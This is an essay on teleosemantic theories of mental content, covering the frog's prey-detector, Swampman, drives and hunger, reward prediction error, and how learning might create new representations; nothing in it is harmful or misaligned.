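In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the machinery that aims and fires the tongue. That machinery spread because it fed frogs, which it did when R corresponded to food where the tongue struck. R therefore means that there is frog food there. Many think Millikan has solved the distal content problem for innate states, because food, rather than a pattern of light on the retina, nourished the frogs.

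One objection to Millikan's theory is that the frog needed more than food, including oxygen and gravity. Those were present whether or not R occurred, so Millikan's defenders can exclude them by counting only conditions specific to R. They have more difficulty excluding the absence of infection in the fly and the absence of a hungry crow nearby. Critics argued that the theory implies that R means something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that R could mean this only if the frog's eye had the function of producing signals that matched such conditions, and nothing that reaches the eye carries information about them.

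On this reply, the producer helps limit the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* report that Millikan rejects the common reading on which only the consumer matters. This raises the question of why the eye's inability to detect nutrition doesn't also exclude food. The best answer is probably that light from a small dark moving thing carries some information about food but none about crows.

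Neander starts with the sensory system that produces the signal. On her theory, the system has the function of going into a certain state in response to a certain cause, and the state represents that cause. Selection can favour only sensitivities that ancestral systems had. Frogs' eyes have never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for responding to it. They did respond to small, dark, moving things, and selection favoured that response because such things were often food. R therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there.

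Neander adds a second condition to exclude the pattern of light on the retina from what R represents. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round, so R represents the object. Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether this condition fits the rest of her theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but that it gives the wrong contents in some cases, perhaps including smell, and he has proposed a modified version. In 2019 Justin Garson suggested that Neander use a strategy like Dretske's instead, and Schulte replied in 2022. Whether distant content requires learning is therefore still debated.

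On Neander's theory, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. But frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and on this theory their signals are false.

### Shea's account

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agrees with Millikan that content should explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, but does not require a separate consumer. He begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces from a range of starting points and in a range of circumstances, and that natural selection, learning or the animal's own survival has stabilised. A frog's fly-catching meets both conditions, because the frog can catch flies at many positions, and catching them is part of the reason frogs have this ability today. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the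 first condition.

The frog's signal R correlates with little black things, but this correlation explains why snapping fed frogs only if we add that little black things are often nutritious. R also correlates with nutritious flying objects, and this correlation explains the feeding on its own. Shea calls the second correlation unmediated and holds that unmediated correlations determine content.

Shea concludes that R's content is still indeterminate between the biological category *fly* and the ecological category *nutritious flying object*, because the two explain the frog's success about equally well. He says R represents something "flyish" and thinks this indeterminacy is acceptable in such a simple system.

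### A pond with invented numbers

Suppose that R occurs 1,000 times in a certain pond, always because something small, dark and moving is in the right place. Of these things, 600 are flies, 100 are edible flying beetles and 300 are drifting seeds. All the numbers here are invented. Given R, the probability of something small, dark and moving is 1, the probability of food is 0.7 and the probability of a fly is 0.6. If ancestral ponds were the same, the theories give these results:

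| Theory | What R represents | False signals in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, with strict indication | Something small, dark and moving, or a pattern of light | 0 |
| Millikan | Frog food | 300 |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | 0 |
| Shea | Indeterminate between a fly and a nutritious flying object | 300, with no settled answer for the 100 beetles |

Choosing the condition that R makes most probable does not settle what R represents. This rule would favour the small dark moving thing over food, but "food or a seed" also has a probability of 1. As Shea points out, an either-or condition is always at least as probable as each of its parts, so the rule would often select contents that nobody would accept.

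Comparing how much the signal R raises each probability doesn't settle what R represents either. Suppose that something small, dark and moving is in the right place 10% of the time, that 70% of these things are food, and that all the food in the pond looks like this. The probability of food is then 0.07 before R occurs. R raises the probability of a small, dark, moving thing from 0.1 to 1 and that of food from 0.07 to 0.7, so it multiplies both by ten.

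The content each theory assigns to R also stays the same when the probability that a moving thing is edible changes. If seeds drift in until only 5% of the moving things are edible, Millikan's theory implies that 950 of every 1,000 signals are false, but R still means food because food is what nourished the frog's ancestors. On Neander's theory, all 1,000 signals are still true.

Shea uses probabilities in a different test. He asks which correlation would most improve the animal's success if it were stronger, and most reduce it if it were weaker. In the original pond, the frog gets 700 meals from 1,000 strikes. Raising the probability of food given R from 0.7 to 0.8 would give it 800 meals, and lowering it to 0.6 would give it 600. The correlation with small dark moving things is already perfect. If it fell to 0.9, and the same share of those things were edible, the frog would still get 630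 meals, so the test favours food. Shea treats the test only as fallible evidence, and its result depends on counting meals. If we counted catches of small dark moving things instead, it would favour the correlation with those things.

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) makes a related objection to Shea's whole account. She accepts that the correlations are objective but says there are too many of them. R is no more directly related to nutritious flying objects than to small dark moving things, and the first relation only looks more direct because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. She thinks we choose it because we prefer the simpler explanation it gives. She concludes that content is a convenient gloss on the mechanism and that science could explain the frog's behaviour without it.

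Shea holds that causal explanation is objective and that other sciences rely on it too. He has a good case for describing the task in terms of food, since a frog that caught 1,000 seeds would have starved. But this shows what the tongue strike is for, and Neander can agree while still denying that the visual signal is about food.

### Whether selection can choose between contents

Fodor used the frog to argue that selection can't determine content. Suppose that in the frog's environment all flies, and only flies, are small dark moving things. Any benefit frogs got from snapping at flies, they also got from snapping at small dark moving things. We therefore can't determine from its history whether the frog's detector is a detector of flies or of small dark moving things, which is known as the problem of content indeterminacy.

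The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and properties that always occur together can have different effects. Shea notes that being small and black does not nourish a frog. Selection therefore favoured the tongue strike because it caught something nutritious. Neander also appeals to causation, but she considers what causes the signal, and the prey's nutritional value does not. Both replies give the signal a determinate content, but not the same content.

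Neander illustrated the underlying difficulty with an example about antelopes. Suppose that selection favoured a change in the shape of their haemoglobin. The new shape increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground with richer pasture, which improved their health and helped them reproduce. All of these effects contributed to selection, so all of them seem to belong to the function of the new shape. The frog's detector likewise responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed it. This problem remains even if the cue and the target often occur without each other, so it doesn't depend on the unrealistic assumption in Fodor's example.

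One way to decide what a signal represents is to count only what the part of the animal that produces it can do by itself. The frog's visual system can detect things but can't feed the frog without a tongue, which favours the view that the signal represents the cue. Shea rejects this restriction because he thinks the success of behaviour depends on the animal's surroundings as well as its internal parts. If a toad moves to a place full of small black inedible things, it will do badly, and saying that it correctly detected them as small black things does not explain why.

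Nicholas Agar combines the candidate contents into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties so often occur together. Shea objects with the example of a frog that spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of which are in pitcher plants. The plant explains why the frog's cues occur together, but spawning would succeed just as well in a pool somewhere else. He concludes that the frog represents water. This seems right if content is supposed to explain success, though Martínez need not accept that assumption.

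Karl Bergman argues that we can accept indeterminacy in what the frog's signal represents, because it resembles ordinary vagueness and probably doesn't extend to human beliefs. This would also explain why philosophers have disagreed about the frog for so long. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin are more sceptical and conclude that the relation teleosemantics explains between animals and the world is too poor to be mental content. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection relies on two separate requirements: that content can be true or false, and that it can distinguish between different ways of picking out the same thing. The frog's signal could meet the first without meeting the second.

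### The kimu

Paul Pietroski's objection, aimed mainly at theories like Millikan's, uses the example of imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red of the rising sun. Selection favours the mutation only because it keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

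On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski found this absurd, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf, might not recognise one, and would join a crowd of snorf if somebody planted a red flag among them. On Neander's theory, the state represents red.

Millikan accepts that kimu represent the snorf-free direction, and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. Shea also accepts the claim for sufficiently simple kimu. He suspects our contrary intuitions come from imagining that kimu consciously see and enjoy red, as we would.

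Everyone agrees that the red flag would fool the kimu, so that case doesn't decide the question. Pietroski's point about recognition is more troublesome. Other innate circuits also protect animals from things they have never met, so anyone who denies that the kimu's state is about snorf will probably have to say the same of those circuits. Neander and Schulte would accept this. They argue that, according to scientific theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether it is good to eat, whereas on Millikan's theory the frog represents only the deeper property.

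### Swampman

All these theories depend on history, which Donald Davidson's Swampman lacks. In this thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy walks, talks and greets his friends, but none of its parts has ancestors, so none has a selected-effect function. On standard teleosemantics, it has no beliefs and perceives nothing, although no one could tell it from the original.

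Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions about Swampman may be mistaken. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H2O, though such water is impossible. Similarly, we can imagine a Swampman with thoughts even if having a certain history is part of what a thought is. Papineau replies that teleosemantics concerns the actual world, which contains no Swampmen.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because evolution produces similar cases. An ancestor of today's frogs was the first to have a mutation that improved its aim at small dark moving things. Its new signal worked as well as the same signal did in its offspring, but had no history of selection. On a strict reading, the signal was about nothing in that first frog and came to be about food only in later generations.

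Shea argues that a creature without history has no successes or failures for content to explain. He imagines two swamp systems, one that reliably catches moving objects and one that reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand, each in many different circumstances. Without a history, nothing makes catching a success and missing a failure. His account also makes the period without content short, because a behaviour can be stabilised by contributing to the animal's own survival. The first frog with the mutation could therefore acquire meaningful signals within its lifetime.

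Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining a trait's function in terms of what would contribute to the animal's fitness, not the trait's history. A Swampman could then have content immediately, but other philosophers have heavily criticised this definition. A historical definition causes little difficulty for most innate circuits, since selection has had many generations to act on them.

### What the choice means for innate states

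In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, the crude detector in the gosling's midbrain is the producer, and the second circuit, which it trains, is a consumer. On a theory like Millikan's, the detector's signal is about whatever had to be in view for this training to help the gosling's ancestors, which was their mother. On Neander's theory, the signal is about something like a moving outline.

What an innate signal represents affects how it relates to learned concepts. If a gosling's innate signal is about its mother, the signal and the concept the gosling acquires weeks later can be about the same thing. Learning would then improve the gosling's ability to recognise something its brain already represented. If the signal is about an outline, the later concept must get its connection to the mother from somewhere else, perhaps from functions that learning creates.

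Consumer theories also need to identify the consumer, which is easy for beavers but may be hard in a brain. One innate signal might turn the animal's head, speed up its heart and train its cortex, and the conditions under which each use succeeded could differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unclear whether the producer-consumer model fits anything as complex as a vertebrate brain. Shea's account is more flexible because it can assign different contents to different stages of processing. In the human visual system, for example, early stages represent size, shape and movement, and later stages use these to identify a fly.

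Even the real frog may process visual signals in stages. When Lettvin and colleagues recorded from cells deeper in the part of the brain where the optic fibres end, they found none that behaved like the fibres, and the cells responded to areas of the visual field more than 30 degrees across. The fibres might therefore represent small dark shapes while some later state represents prey. This would partly support both Neander's and Millikan's views, but it isn't possible in the philosophers' simplified frog, which has only one detector cell.

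Experiments that separate the cue from the target aren't enough to decide between the theories, because Millikan and Neander both expect a frog to snap at a pellet. Finding out exactly which pellets the frog snaps at helps to establish what the signal represents on Neander's theory, whereas on Millikan's it shows how easily the signal can be false.

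## Theories of what drives and reward signals represent

A frog's visual signal can be false, but it is hard to see how hunger could be false in the same way. Someone who is hungry in a house with no food wants something they don't have, but they haven't made a mistake about the house. Hunger is a drive, which is a motivational state that is tied to a bodily need and moves an animal to act. A reward signal is a neural signal that strengthens the behaviour or thought before it. It changes what the animal will do next time, so it also does more than represent how things are.

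Philosophers ask what would satisfy a drive or desire, whereas they ask what would make a perception true. A state's satisfaction condition is the outcome that would fulfil it. When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief ought to change, but when a desire doesn't match, its owner has a reason to change the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes motor instructions, which the body can execute correctly or incorrectly.

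Hunger raises the puzzle of cue and target again. Suppose a hungry person fills up on artificially sweetened jelly, which tastes sweet and stretches the stomach but provides almost no energy. The jelly satisfies their hunger if hunger is a desire to eat or to taste something sweet, but not if it is a desire for energy. In the second case, the person stops feeling hungry without getting what they desire, much like a gosling following a box.

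### What selection favoured a desire for

David Papineau holds that the content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing. Hunger led our ancestors to eat, which gave them energy. If energy is the effect that counts, a jelly that provides no energy doesn't satisfy hunger. The theory also explains why ending a desire is different from satisfying it. Drugs such as Ozempic can end hunger without food, but nobody would say the drug was what the hungry person wanted.

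Sexual desire is a problem for this theory because it is a desire for sex, not offspring. Selection favoured it because it led to offspring, so the theory implies that its content is offspring. Yet couples can satisfy it completely while using contraception, and conceiving in a clinic does not satisfy it at all.

Papineau could reply that offspring come at the end of a long chain, in which sexual desire causes various movements that lead to sex, then conception and eventually grandchildren. Every link contributed to selection, as with Neander's antelopes, so the theory needs a rule for choosing one. The earliest link is the wrong choice because nobody desires particular muscle movements. A better rule is to choose the first outcome that the different behaviours have in common. Animals travel, court and fight rivals, and all of this leads to mating, after which pregnancy proceeds without further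 desire. By this rule, sexual desire is for sex and hunger is for eating, so the jelly does satisfy hunger.

The rule separates what a drive is for from the effects for which selection favoured it. That seems right for sex, which comes months before birth, but it doesn't settle the gosling's case. A gosling that walks, swims and goes round obstacles ends up close to the thing it is following. For its ancestors, getting close to a moving outline and getting close to their mothers were the same event under two descriptions. The rule is about where to stop in a chain of events, so we can't use it to choose between two descriptions of the same event.

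According to Dretske (1988), a drive is for whatever it makes reinforcing. A thirsty rat is much more likely than one that isn't thirsty to repeat behaviour that got it water, so thirst is for water. On this account, sexual desire is for sex rather than offspring, because sex can reinforce the behaviour that led to it, while a birth comes far too late to do so.

It is less clear what hunger makes reinforcing. When a hungry animal returns to a place where it found food, the taste, the act of swallowing or the later rise in nutrients may have strengthened its behaviour. Matthen points out in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* that food and sweets are rewards for rats as well as people, whereas blood sugar recovers only after a delay. If the taste is what reinforces, then on Dretske's account hunger is for a taste. Dretske could say that food reinforces *by means of* its taste, but this raises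 the distal content problem again, since hunger could be for the food or for its taste, which is the nearer cause.

### Signals that report and command

Ruth Millikan holds that the simplest signals both describe the world and direct action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these two sorts of content indicative and imperative, and a signal with both is a pushmi-pullyu representation. A beaver's tail slap, for example, means both that there is danger and that other beavers should dive. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain that in basic systems each signal corresponds to one state of the world and prompts one act. More complex systems can have some signals that only describe and others that only direct.

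This suggests that hunger combines a report that the body is low on energy with a command to eat. The report can be false even when the command is obeyed, as when someone with ample energy reserves feels hungry and eats a slice of cake.

Matthen denies that hunger indicates any single fact about the body or its surroundings. On this view, hunger is part of the body's strategy for keeping its reserves steady, and no one fact holds whenever that strategy calls for a meal. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, when they smell something delicious, and even when they wrongly believe that they ate less than usual at their last meal. Matthen says that the body releases ghrelin, a hormone that produces hunger, in all these cases, so the hunger is as genuine as hunger after a long fast. Hunger also has to stop before the body has recovered its energy, since digestion takes time and people would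 otherwise go on eating for hours. Matthen compares the way hunger works to the way an animal curls up in cold air before its temperature has fallen.

This is a good objection to the view that hunger reports an energy shortage, but a weaker one to Millikan, who could say that hunger reports that now is a good time to eat. Matthen himself says that the appetite system's job is to determine when it is right to eat. The remaining disagreement is over whether "a good time to eat" is a fact that hunger reports or just a description of when obeying the command would help. For Millikan there is little difference between the two, because she defines what a signal reports as the condition under which responding to it helps.

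Imperative theories treat drives as commands that report nothing. Colin Klein holds that hunger is a command from the body, which a person can obey or disobey but which is neither true nor false. On his strict reading, a command gives someone a reason to act only if that person accepts the authority behind it, as soldiers accept an officer's. Klein argues that we accept our bodies as authorities in this sense. Matthen replies that hunger can motivate eating without any such acceptance. A hungry dog eats what is in its bowl without recognising anyone's authority or knowing that eating will restore its energy or end its hunger.

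If these states are instructions, we need a way to distinguish instructions from mere causes. The firing of a motor neuron makes a muscle contract, but it would be odd to call the firing an instruction. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such a state a trigger. On Ward's account, a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. One example is a state in the premotor cortex that makes a monkey grasp an object, using whichever fingers and arm movements suit the object's shape and position. Saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain why the monkey succeeds across such varied conditions.

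Hunger passes this test, since it can send someone to the fridge, a shop or a neighbour's house. The gosling's urge to follow also passes if the bird changes its route when something blocks its way. A simple reflex would fail. Ward admits that the test depends on how finely we divide up behaviour. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, even a heartbeat would count as an instruction to circulate the blood. Ward suggests letting scientists' explanatory aims settle which differences matter, or counting two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the signal treats them differently.

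Some philosophers who model communication as a game between a sender and a receiver have proposed nearly the opposite, that a signal is a command if the receiver always responds in the same way and a report if the receiver deliberates. By that standard hunger would be mostly a report, because people respond to it in many ways. Ward answers that these philosophers assume the signal represents something and ask only what sort of content it has. The two views also conflict less if we describe the response more broadly, because going to the fridge and going to the shop are different movements but both are ways of getting something to eat.

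### Schroeder's reward theory

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, later joined by Nomy Arpaly, defines desire by its connection with learning. Under their reward theory, desiring something for its own sake means having a brain in which representing that thing as obtained contributes to a reward learning signal. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) compares a desire to a light bulb connected to a switch. The bulb stays connected when the light is off, and in the same way someone asleep can still want to be a good parent.

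Schroeder chose learning because action and pleasure both seem separable from desire. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from doing so and sees no point in it. He has the disposition to act but doesn't seem to want the radios on. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, uses the opposite case of Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot move but hope for sunshine and delight in it. Tan also describes a study of heroin addicts who pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they had rated as worthless. These cases support the claim that action and pleasure are only usual effects of desire, though they don't by themselves show that learning is essential to it.

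The theory's most important assumption is about what the reward system can receive. According to Pober, Schroeder allows it to receive representations of any perceptual or cognitive kind. This is easy to accept for a sweet taste, since genes could connect taste nerves to a reward circuit. In one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples, however, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. The smile sets off a learning signal, plausibly because Juan wants her approval. His concept of approval is learned, so the argument from addresses applies again.

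So the theory presupposes that the reward system can already respond to some learned representations. It could still be true, because it describes what a desire for approval is once a brain has the right connection, without explaining how that connection formed. Ordinary reward learning might create the connection, since things that regularly predict reward can acquire value, and Pober notes that people can come to want them for their own sake. But reward learning has to start from something already rewarding.

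On Schroeder's theory, desires also get their content from other representations. A taste signal in a newborn's brain might represent sweetness or food, and the newborn wants whichever one it represents. The theory doesn't determine which, so answering that question requires settling the dispute between Millikan and Neander over what perceptual signals represent.

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Schroeder chose the wrong ones. The system tracks both the reward an animal is receiving and the reward it expects, and Schroeder's theory identifies desires with the former. In one of Pober's examples, Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them to please her host and loves them. In another, Homer remembers a chocolate bar from his childhood, buys one with his mouth watering and finds it far too sweet. Schroeder's theory seems to imply that Marge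 had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted the chocolate.

Its defenders can say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober admits that such replies are possible and relies more on an argument from timing. Desires make us pursue things, so they must be active before we get them. The brain's response to receiving a reward comes too late to cause the pursuit. Pober therefore identifies a desire with a standing readiness to respond to signs that the desired thing is coming, as a monkey's reward system responds to a light that predicts juice.

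Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it, because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. In their view, the received reward doesn't represent anything. It can't misrepresent how much reward the animal is getting, because it *is* that amount. Pober thinks this argument relies on a mistaken idea of what desires must be like. But Pober's own theory has an awkward consequence for innate states. Under that theory, an animal desires something only if its brain has already paired it with predictive signs, so an animal that hasn't yet learned any signs of milk doesn't want milk unless its genes supply the pairing.

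Schroeder located the reward system in the dopamine cells of the midbrain and the circuits they connect with, but Pober notes that some neuroscientists have questioned whether those circuits compute reward.

### Whether hunger is a desire

Butlin (2017), in *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, objects to Schroeder's theory because it fails to separate desires sharply from basic drives. Butlin's evidence comes from incentive learning experiments, in which hunger does not make a rat work harder for an unfamiliar food until the rat has eaten that food while hungry. On this view, as Matthen reports it, hunger acts indirectly by changing what the animal finds rewarding. An animal would acquire a desire for a particular food by eating it. Hunger itself would then adjust the strength of reward rather than represent a goal, and we might not need to specify what it is directed at.

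Matthen argues that hunger is a desire to eat that does not derive from a desire for anything else. One reason is that hunger competes with other considerations when people choose what to do, unlike a reflex or a compulsion. For example, a professor who has had only coffee since seven will normally notice at one in the afternoon that he is hungry and eat. If he is absorbed in a difficult paper, he may not notice and won't eat. If he has to examine a doctoral student, he can decide to wait. Hunger also differs from the stomach pangs that sometimes come with it, since people are often mildly hungry at mealtimes without feeling anything in the stomach.

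Matthen's other reason is that people learn from satisfying hunger. If a hungry visitor wanders down an obscure street and finds something delicious, she is more likely to go that way the next time she is hungry there. Schroeder had suggested that hunger is a fleeting desire derived from a standing desire in the hypothalamus to keep the body's energy steady. But on Schroeder's theory, satisfying a derived desire is not itself rewarding, so the reward would be the return to balance rather than the meal. Matthen finds this implausible, and adds that the person is hungry, not the hypothalamus.

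Matthen attributes his disagreement with Schroeder and Butlin to different views of what makes a desire derived. He counts a desire as derived only if its owner reasons from a more general desire, whereas they also count cases in which the body applies a general disposition to its present condition. This difference explains much of the disagreement with Schroeder, but not the one with Butlin, who argues from animal behavior that hunger is not a desire.

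Both of Matthen's main examples are consistent with Butlin's view. The visitor may have learned to like that street because hunger made the food rewarding, as Butlin would expect. The professor has eaten lunch while hungry thousands of times, so he could have learned that food is worth having when he is hungry. To test one view against the other, we need animals without that experience, such as the rats. If Butlin is right about what the rats show, the innate part of wanting food has less content than Matthen thinks, and the rest comes from experience.

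### Reward prediction error

Neuroscientists describe one reward signal precisely enough to write it down. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets, together with whatever it now expects, and what it expected a moment earlier:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the animal's estimate of the future reward to expect in its earlier situation, and V(s′) is the same estimate for its new situation. (Fuller versions reduce V(s′) slightly because it lies further in the future.) The animal then corrects its earlier estimate by adding a fraction of the error, α, known as the learning rate:

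new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, which has a reward of 1. Suppose the mouse has heard the sound before, gives it a value of 0.4, and expects nothing more after the cheese. The prediction error is 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the sound rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The same cheese will produce an error of only 0.3 next time, and no error once the mouse fully expects it. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* recounts that dopamine cells in monkeys behave much like this, firing more for unexpected juice than for expected juice.

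Shea (2012), in *Reward prediction error signals are meta-representational*, argues that a reward prediction error signal is about one of the animal's own representations, rather than about a reward such as cheese or juice. On his test, a signal is meta-representational only if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. A remark that the price on a tag is higher than last week's would pass, because its truth depends on the price shown, but a remark that the tag came from a cheap printer would not. A prediction error of 0.6 passes because it is correct only if the animal's estimate was 0.6 too low.

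Shea thinks the signal has directive as well as descriptive content. It represents that the estimate differs from the present feedback by a certain amount, and it directs the system to revise the estimate in proportion. This makes it what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, although both contents concern something inside the animal. The claim doesn't credit mice with thoughts about their thoughts, because no concepts or self-awareness are involved. Pain and Mann extend the argument to theories on which the whole brain works by correcting predictions, where an error signal would be about the prediction it corrects.

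A deflationist might reply that we can describe the signal without representations of representations. Perhaps an error of 0.6 just means that things have gone better than usual by 0.6, which is a fact about the world. But suppose that the sound is usually followed by a reward of 0.8, while the mouse still values the sound at only 0.4. If the mouse now gets 0.8, the error is 0.4. Nothing has gone better than usual, so on the deflationary reading the signal is false. Yet it has done what it should, by moving the estimate towards the right figure. The deflationist could take "usual" to mean the average of what this mouse has received so far. But if random noise in the brain had lowered the stored estimate, the signal would depend on that estimate rather than the mouse's history, and would still correct the estimate.

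A more radical reply is that the signal has no content and simply strengthens or weakens connections. Ward's test gives this some support, since an error of a given size seems to change an estimate in only one way, which makes it look like a trigger. Shea's supporters can answer that this causal story explains why the estimate changed but not why the change was an improvement. Pain and Mann make this point about error signals generally, arguing that the system's later predictions are more accurate when the signal is right about the error. If prediction errors represent anything, they seem to represent errors in the animal's estimates.

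### Food, value or neither

Shea's argument concerns the prediction error δ and leaves open what the reward r is about. Prediction errors aren't about food, because the same error of 0.6 could follow cheese, water or a warm nest. An error's connection with cheese lies in which estimate it changes. According to a blog post on Shea's paper, *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), the brain must somehow attach values to particular actions and cues, and we understand the structure of these values less well than we understand the errors that correct them.

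The reward signal itself is more plausibly about food, at least near its source, where a circuit that responds only to sweet tastes might represent sugar or nourishment. But once the brain has combined sweetness, warmth and relief from thirst into a single quantity, that quantity alone doesn't show which of them produced it. If it represents anything, it represents something they share, most likely their value.

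De Font-Reaulx defends a version of this view, in which reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, basic value, much as patterns on the retina are evidence about distance. The proposal is meant to avoid problems with two other accounts of reward. If reward is just an innate signal that food, sex or injury sets off, and animals aim to maximise it, then love and science are only ways of getting more of the signal, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces it. If reward is the achievement of goals such as proving a theorem, it is hard to explain how anyone learns those goals, since learning seems to need a target already. On De Font-Reaulx's account, pressing the button would give a person misleading evidence about value, as an optical illusion can about distance.

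On this view a reward signal can mislead. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an animal whose basic value lies in healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar, so its estimates will never settle on the right values. Our jelly eater would be another example. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in regulating motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes estimates of it accurate. Without an answer, we can't say that the animal's basic value lies in healthy eating rather than in sweetness.

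Evolution could supply the answer. *Pleasure and Desire* proposes that pleasure and displeasure have correctness conditions because they carry information about what is biologically good or bad for an animal, though they don't represent biological value *as such*. The sweetness of the jelly would then be a small error. Arpaly and Schroeder would disagree, because they think received reward represents nothing and so can't be mistaken. Their view fits the equation, in which r is a given number, but the equation doesn't explain why animals have the rewards they do.

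The teaching signal in Byrnes's sketch of imprinting raises the same issue. If the signal is only a command to the second circuit to respond to whatever is in view, a gosling that imprints on a box has carried it out perfectly. The gosling has made an error only if the signal also represents that the gosling's mother is in view.

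## How learning under a fixed reward could create new content

If the content of a brain state depends on what natural selection favoured it for, it is hard to explain how anyone can think about traffic lights, which our distant ancestors never encountered. This problem of novel contents also arises for other animals, since a laboratory rat can learn about levers and buzzers.

Whether something is novel depends on how we describe it. Polo Camacho and Symons, in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, point out that a coyote may never have met a particular rabbit, though it has met other rabbits. A gosling's mother is novel in a similar way, because although geese have always had mothers, a gosling can't have inherited information through natural selection about what its own mother looks like. So even for imprinting, we need to explain how experience adds content.

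On one account, learning is itself a kind of selection and creates new functions within an animal's lifetime. On another, learned states inherit their functions from the evolved mechanisms that produce them. The genome fixes which cues an animal finds rewarding before the animal has learned anything, and this is a problem for both accounts.

### Red things and blue things

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau (2019) use the example of a rat to defend the view that learning is selection. The rat is in an unfamiliar place where the red things are edible and the blue things are not. One neuron in its brain, N1, fires when there is something red, and another, N2, fires when there is something blue. Both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat, N1 through synapse S1 and N2 through synapse S2.

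When the rat approaches a red thing, S1 is active and the rat gets food. When it approaches a blue thing, S2 is active and the rat tries to eat but gets nothing. As a result, S1 survives and S2 disappears.

S1 survived because it caused feeding, so causing feeding is its function, just as pumping blood is the function of the heart. On a consumer theory such as Millikan's, S1 when active represents that something edible is there, because that must be true for the rat's feeding to succeed. On a producer theory such as Neander's, it represents that something red is there. If the rat later bites a red pebble, S1's signal was false on the consumer theory but true on the producer theory. Garson and Papineau prefer the consumer reading, but they think learning creates new representations on either theory.

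They also argue that real brains work roughly like this. An unexpected reward releases dopamine, which plausibly strengthens only the synapses involved in the rewarded behaviour. The same account could apply to a whole group of synapses, such as those that respond most strongly to a dog.

Whether the example involves a new content is less clear. If S1 means that something edible is there, the rat has only learned a new sign of something that rats could presumably represent already. If S1 means that something red is there, N1 was responding to red things before the rat learned anything. On the consumer reading, an animal that learned only in this way could find many new signs of food, water and danger, but its learned states would never be about anything else.

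To explain concepts of things like traffic lights, Garson and Papineau turn to Millikan's idea that people keep concepts that give them consistent judgments. Suppose someone has a single concept that applies to both candyfloss and fibreglass insulation. They taste candyfloss and judge that it's sweet, then taste fibreglass and judge that it isn't. The contradiction gives them a reason to drop the concept or split it in two. Garson and Papineau offer this only as a sketch, but it would explain how people acquire concepts of things that bring no reward, because the test is consistency.

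### Whether selection requires copying

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, objected to an earlier version of Papineau's view, arguing that selection requires reproduction. Waves wear away the softer rocks on a beach and leave the harder ones, but hardness isn't *for* resisting waves. The waves merely sort the rocks, because rocks don't have offspring that inherit their hardness. Synapses don't have offspring either, so perhaps reward merely sorts them.

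Kingsbury allowed that selection may explain how a pigeon learns to peck a button for food, if we count each peck as a descendant of earlier pecks. But people acquire many beliefs in other ways. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually hasn't tried several rival beliefs and kept the most useful one.

Even if selection gives functions to the concepts that make up a belief, the belief doesn't automatically get a function from them. Suppose parts from several machines came together by accident and formed something that opened cans. Each part would have a function, but the whole would not have the function of opening cans.

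Garson and Papineau reply that the requirement of reproduction is arbitrary. They think a thing can acquire a function through differential persistence, by lasting longer than its rivals because of something it does. They exclude rocks on a beach because how fast one rock erodes doesn't affect the others, whereas synapses compete. Selection among neurons can also build on its earlier results. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre that wins a place in the brain's visual area can grow new branches, which could then compete in turn.

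Critics objected that some rocks do affect one another, such as rocks that smash together as they roll down a mountain. In a later paper, Garson revised the theory to exclude these cases. It now requires the members of a population to affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, which the rolling rocks don't have.

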